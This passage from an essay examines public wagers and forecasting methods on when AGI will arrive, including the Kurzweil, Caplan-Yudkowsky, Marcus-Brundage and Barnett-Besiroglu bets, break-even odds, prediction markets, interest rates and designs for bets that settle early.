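Even a computer that imitated people perfectly would often fail the ranking test. The judges could only rank the four participants at random, so the computer would pass just 56 percent of the time in any one trial. A session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil did not specify how many the computer must pass. On the ranking alone, such a computer would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 percent chance of passing all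 three. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground will settle such details, so its choices could decide the bet.

The bet is still open. In a much shorter three-party test in 2025, people picked one language model as the human about as often as they picked the real person. That year, Metaculus users answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

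In 2017, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky received $100 and will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. According to *Betting on bad futures*, the economist Garett Jones had suggested this kind of advance payment to the pessimist in 2012.

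Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AGI arrived years earlier. The bet therefore concerns what AGI would do and has very little to do with when it arrives. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

The wager between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his skepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is much closer to a bet on AGI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, lists their ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others need an expert, and the hardest include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will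 give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

AI can fail only two tasks, so it has to complete at least one of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome, which may take months. They will have to settle questions such as what makes a discovery Nobel-caliber and how much human help is too much. In January 2025, Metaculus users answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance, but that was before most of the advances that now make the bet look closer.

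One well-known bet has already ended. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, a score above 90 percent on MATH and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. They also offered a version running to 2030, in which their opponents would risk three dollars to win one. Two people accepted.

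Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline. Barnett had reviewed the milestones and decided that the predictions were poor even for someone with medium or long timelines. For example, he had thought that random guessing scored 20 percent on one of the tests, when it scores 25 percent. He would have had little reason to check his predictions if he had only given them in a survey.

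But the loss did not refute the belief behind the bet. Barnett had also said that there was a huge gap between AI doing well on a few benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. He could have lost on all seven milestones and still expected AGI late in the century, though he did move to much earlier dates.

### What the odds reveal

Someone who risks $*a* to win $*b* should want at least an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of winning. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he should be at least 91 percent sure. Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance, so he could have signed whether he thought his chance was 10 percent or 99 percent. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. A bet gives only a minimum for each person's confidence of winning, and often one of these minimums is too low to be of much use.

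The calculation for a prepaid bet includes interest. At 3 percent a year after inflation, borrowing $100 for thirteen years means repaying $147. Yudkowsky repays $200 only if the world survives, so he breaks even if the chance that AI ends the world is 27 percent, since 0.73 × $200 is about $147.

Caplan has made two similar bets. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) reports that Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, received $250 and will owe $500 in 2030 under the same rules. His *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes the other bet, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in twenty years would take average growth of 7.2 percent a year. Caplan is also the judge. If either man dies, neither side owes money,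 but a backup judge will still name a winner.

Colbourn's largest bet is with Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal charities. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

| Bet | Side expecting dramatic change | Chance at which that side breaks even | Settles |
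|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Kurzweil | 50%, before fees | End of 2029 |
| End of the world, 2017 | Yudkowsky | 27% | Start of 2030 |
| End of the world, 2026 | Colbourn | About 44% | Start of 2030 |
| Human survival, 2024 | Colbourn | 44% | End of 2027 |
| World output | Karnofsky | 17% | End of 2044 |
| Ten tasks | Brundage | 91% | End of 2027 |
| Seven milestones, 2026 version | Opponents of Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
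| Seven milestones, 2030 version | Opponents of Barnett and Besiroglu | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |

The prepaid rows assume a 3 percent real interest rate. None of these figures is a probability of AGI by a given date. Both men in the bet on ten tasks agree that success would be strong evidence of generality, but even that test leaves out physical work.

Barnett and Besiroglu's odds show how easily a bet can fail to test the claim it targets. They were responding to a post that put the chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous abilities above 30 percent. A reader pointed out that someone could believe this and still refuse to bet at odds that required a probability of 50 or 75 percent. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones fell far short of AGI and should therefore be much more likely, but other readers did not think AI would have to meet milestones such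 as washing dishes before it became dangerous.

### Motives other than winning

The break-even figures assume that people bet to make money, but Colbourn's main aim was to show how seriously he takes the risk from AI. He also thought €10,000 would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028, and he expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. Several readers told him he could have borrowed more cheaply, since doubling the debt in under four years is about 21 percent a year. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, though he could get loans against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent.

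Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so for him the bet depended almost entirely on whether Colbourn would pay. He assumed that stocks would return 5 percent a year after inflation. To match that return, he needed to get back 60 percent of the promised sum on average, and he expected to get 90 percent.

Such payments are hard to guarantee. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000 and considered using a house as security, but he heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a different legal form, under which bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date.

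Marcus and Brundage deliberately weakened their own incentives by promising to donate their full stakes whoever wins. If Brundage loses, he gives up control over where $20,000 goes but pays no extra money. The main return on a public bet is often publicity, which can reward people for extreme positions as well as accurate ones.

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2025) also offers to bet against early superintelligence. He will pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolves by the end of 2028, and wants $10,000 if it does not. He wrote to several prominent people who worry about AI, but none accepted. He suspects that people refuse because they do not really believe in short timelines.

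There are other good reasons to refuse a bet. One reader, who expects superintelligence to be bad news, saw a choice between being dead with $10,000 and alive without it. Suppose a believer who wins an even-money bet has only an 80 percent chance of being paid after superintelligence arrives, and that money keeps its value. The believer then needs a 56 percent chance of winning to break even, because 0.8 × 56 roughly equals the 44 percent chance of having to pay. Someone who expects superintelligence to make money useless should refuse however likely they are to win. A refused bet is therefore much weaker evidence about someone's beliefs than an accepted one.

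### A loan until 2075

These problems grow with time. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone who doubts AGI will come by 2075 lends $100 to someone who expects it. The borrower repays an agreed sum, adjusted for inflation, only if there is no AGI by the end of 2075. At 3 percent real interest, $100 grows 4.26-fold over 49 years. If *p* is the chance of AGI by the end of 2075, the repayment at which the loan breaks even is:

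$426 / (1 − *p*)

A lender who puts *p* at 50 percent needs a repayment of at least $851, while a borrower who puts it at 90 percent would accept up to about $4,260. Any repayment between those sums should suit both. Agreeing on $2,000 would imply that the lender put the chance of AGI below 79 percent and the borrower put it above that.

In theory, many terms would suit both sides, but few people would sign such a deal. The borrower's limit assumes that a dollar after AGI will be worth as much to them as a dollar without it. If the borrower instead expects to be dead, or so rich that a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much, an ordinary loan looks better, because repaying $426 after AGI would matter little to them. The most the borrower should then promise is $809, which is less than the lender needs.

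A lender who is 30 when the bet is made will be 79 when repayment is due, and may have to collect it from the borrower's heirs. If the lender thinks repayment is only 50 percent likely, the required sum doubles to $1,702. If there is no risk of default but the lender could earn 5 percent in stocks instead of 3, the required sum is $2,184. The lender and borrower also have to choose a definition of AGI that will still make sense in half a century.

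Long Bets prevents default by holding the money, but charges a lot for it. Kaufman (2019) explains in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that both sides put up equal stakes, and the winner's charity gets the stakes plus half the investment income. If money grows *g*-fold over the period, a $1 stake becomes *g* dollars in an ordinary charitable fund, while a winning bet pays 1 + *g*. To do better than the fund, a bettor therefore needs a chance of winning greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). Assuming returns of 7 percent before inflation, Kaufman found that a bettor who is 90 percent confident breaks even at 32 years. Over 49 years, money would grow 27.5-fold, so both sides would have to be more than 96 percent sure of winning.

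One of the Long Bets programmers replied that nobody uses the site to maximize donations, and that the point is to test two opposing views clearly and in public. But the people who want such a test don't seem to be good forecasters. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern counted more than three times as many false predictions as true ones among those that had expired.

A bet on arrival between 2070 and 2075 would be even less attractive. Suppose a contract pays $100 at the end of 2075 if AGI arrives in those six years. Someone who puts the chance at 7 percent should pay up to $1.64 for the contract today, and someone who puts it at 3 percent should sell it for anything over 70 cents. The difference between those prices is 94 cents, less than the cost of writing the contract.

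### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Surveys and crowd forecasts avoid the problem of collecting money, but someone still has to decide what happened. LEAP leaves that decision to its panelists. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would fit best. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised objections.

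The first objection was that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. People who expected less progress had no scenario to choose. One of the researchers answered that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had made the opposite objection, that the slow scenario had already happened.

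The second objection was more serious. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but first reported the answers as probabilities. Two panelists with very different beliefs about AI could both answer 50 percent for "rapid": one certain that half the panel would choose it, and another who thought it equally likely that everyone or nobody would. The institute accepted the objection and changed its wording in December 2025. It now describes the average expert's 23 percent for "rapid" as a forecast of the share of the panel that will choose that scenario.

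LEAP avoids this confusion in its 2026 question about AGI by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But a panel in 2075 will have few or none of today's members and will have a different idea of an ordinary professional. If most professionals routinely use AI by then, a machine that outperforms the professionals of 2026 might no longer seem remarkable.

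Metaculus instead uses fixed conditions, but one of Grilo's readers argued that a system that was clearly not a general intelligence could meet every condition of a Metaculus question about AGI. The question Grilo chose for his bet measures the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. If nobody can agree when weak AGI arrived, the question might never resolve clearly, and the bet would then end without payment even if superintelligence existed.

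Kurzweil's rules have a similar weakness, because a machine could fail for being too clever to pass for a person. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a market about a high-quality Turing test, thinks this is deliberate, because a machine that passes such an unfair test leaves no room for doubt. The commenter also expects that the committee might want more data than three judges' votes.

### Crowds and prediction markets

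In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That median had moved more than two years earlier since October 2025. The median for weakly general AI was September 2027.

These forecasts are slightly inconsistent. Users also expected superintelligence a median of 28 months after weakly general AI, which would put it in about January 2030, ten months before general AI. Metaculus defines superintelligence as the harder test, so it should not come first. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, traders in a busy market would have a reason to correct such an inconsistency, because they could profit by betting against it. Metaculus users don't have that incentive because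 they stake no money on their forecasts.

Metaculus's crowd forecast has also been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. Six months after that predicted date, the median was still more than a year away.

Traders in prediction markets can profit by correcting a wrong price, but mostly over short periods. At 3 percent real interest, a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2075 if there is no AGI by then is worth only 23 cents today, even to a trader who is certain of winning. A price of 20 cents could therefore mean that traders think AGI very probably won't arrive by then, although it looks like a 20 percent chance. The market could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds, but it would still have to survive for 49 years, and traders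 would have to stay interested in the question.

### Reading interest rates

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using the bond market, where investors already commit trillions of dollars for decades, to judge when AGI is expected. They argued that people who expect AGI should save less, because extra money will matter little to them if AGI makes everyone rich, and they won't be alive to spend it if AGI kills everyone. Lenders who expect AGI should therefore demand a higher real interest rate. Long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

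Their argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate *r*:

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *h* is the yearly chance that they will not be alive, and *g* is the growth rate of their consumption. *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2 percent and people ignore *h*, the rate is 3 percent. If AGI raised growth to 20 percent, the rate would be 21 percent.

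Low interest rates are good evidence that most investors were not confident in AGI, but they cannot rule out that investors gave it a 10 percent chance. Suppose investors were sure that AGI would arrive in twenty years and raise growth to 20 percent. A thirty-year bond should then yield about 9 percent, the average of twenty years at 3 percent and ten years at 21. If they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, the bond would yield about 4.8 percent. At 10 percent, it would yield 3.3 percent, barely more than without AGI.

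Some objections to inferring AGI dates from interest rates resemble the problems with personal bets. An investor who thinks the market is wrong could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait decades for the price to change, and would gain nothing from winning if AGI were fatal. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more so they can own a share of the companies that profit, which would push rates down. Rates also move for many other reasons, such as government borrowing, so a rise would not show that investors had started to expect AGI.

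Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as another signal, because it reflects informed bets by people who can lose money. But a data center can be profitable without AGI, just as a bond can be a good investment for someone who expects AGI in 2072. We can learn little about the 2070s from either market. A thirty-year bond sold today matures in 2056, and AGI in 2072 would affect only the last few years of a fifty-year bond.

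### Five ways to forecast compared

| | Personal bets | Surveys | Tournaments | Prediction markets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Usually two people with strong views | Up to thousands of experts | Selected experts and forecasters | Anyone willing to trade | A few specialists |
| Incentive | Money, publicity, a cause | Little or none | Prizes and rank | Profit | Reputation |
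| Resolution | Agreed terms and sometimes a judge | Often none | Published rules, or a panel | The operator's rules | None, unless someone checks the output |
| Aggregation | None | Mean or median | Median, often after debate | Price | Weights chosen by the modeler |
| Updating | Only if both agree | At the next survey | During the tournament | Continuous | Whenever someone changes an input |
| Usefulness at fifty years | Poor, because of interest and default | Records opinion, with no early check | Needs a substitute for the real outcome | Poor, unless deposits earn interest | Shows what a date requires |

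Bets are weakest at aggregating opinion. Brundage's 91 percent comes from one unusually confident person, and people with moderate views rarely appear in famous wagers because they have little to bet about. A survey can show how widely experts disagree, and a model can show how much slower progress would have to be for AGI to arrive in 2072, but a collection of bets between enthusiasts can do neither.

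But a bet gives an opponent a reason to look for flaws in the definition. The people Grace and colleagues surveyed gave dates for "every task" and "every occupation" that were 69 years apart, and no one objected before the results came out. Two bettors would have noticed the gap, because one of them would have tried to win on the wording. When Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet, everyone could also see whose view had failed and by how much, while a survey respondent who was just as wrong in 2022 stayed anonymous.

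### Bets that settle by 2031

In *Tamay's Shortform*, Besiroglu, writing as Tamay (2022), proposes a way to settle long bets early, so someone who expects AGI in the 2070s could settle a bet on it before then. Two people bet on a distant event, and five years later each gives an intermediary a sealed estimate of its probability. If they then agree to stop, whoever was closer to the average of the two estimates wins. To keep the estimates honest, each person must accept a further bet at the odds they report.

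Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2075 a 90 percent chance, Ben gives it 50 percent, and they bet at 70 percent. If Ana says 92 percent and Ben says 70 percent in 2031, their average is 81 percent, 11 points above the level at which they bet. On a $1,000 contract, Ben therefore pays Ana 11 percent, or $110.

One reader thought people could manipulate this. If Ana had bargained well and they had bet at 55 percent, the average would be 70 even if neither changed their mind, and Ben would owe $150. Another reader doubted that two stubborn people would move toward the truth on a question nobody can test, and suggested betting on nearer events they disagree about.

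The simplest nearer event to bet on is AGI itself. The July forecast on Metaculus implies about a 55 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2031, while someone with a median in the 2070s might put it at 5 percent, so the two sides could easily agree on odds. If AGI had not arrived by then, the result would favor the later date by about two to one, because the person with the later median gave that outcome a 95 percent chance, compared with 45 percent on Metaculus. But a LEAP expert would probably have given it more than 90 percent. A direct bet can therefore separate a forecast of the 2070s from one of the next few years, but hardly from one of mid-century.

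That takes bets on what the slow view says will go wrong in the meantime.

| Claim for the end of 2031 | What a believer in the 2070s is betting on |
|---|---|
| AI produces acceptable work on fewer than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index | Good test scores will not turn into finished office work |
| No robot can wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, with errors in fewer than 1% of trials | Physical work will stay difficult |
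| No company has used more than 10²⁹ operations to train a model | Growth in computing power will slow early |
| LEAP's unconditional median date for AGI is later than 2060 | Experts will move toward the slow view |

The second claim simplifies Barnett and Besiroglu's dish-washing test and matters only to someone whose definition of AGI includes physical work. For the third claim, training runs would pass 10²⁹ operations in 2029 or 2030 if they kept growing at their recent rate. The fourth claim uses 2060 as its threshold instead of the panel's current median of 2057 because five years without AGI should move that median about three years later, even if nobody learns anything else.

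Bets and forecasts both depend on well-chosen thresholds. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three things happen by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000. Two of the conditions are annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and below $400 million at Anthropic. Both companies now earn so much more that Remmelt has effectively lost, but the AI market could have shrunk by more than half without changing the result. Thresholds can also be too easy to reach. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90 percent chance that agents would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by March 2027, and they did so months early.

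Bets on official statistics are easier to judge than bets on AGI dates. Grilo has bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8 percent. But someone who expects AGI in 2030 could agree with Grilo, since companies may take years to replace their staff.

To avoid Barnett's problem, both people should write down beforehand how each result would change their date for AGI. The believer in the 2070s might agree to move to the 2050s if AI completes 90 percent of the freelance projects by 2031, and to keep the original date if it completes fewer than 30 percent. The opponent should make a similar commitment in the other direction. At 3 percent interest, the winnings lose about 14 percent of their value over five years, compared with 77 percent over 49 years, and both people will probably still be alive to pay after five years.
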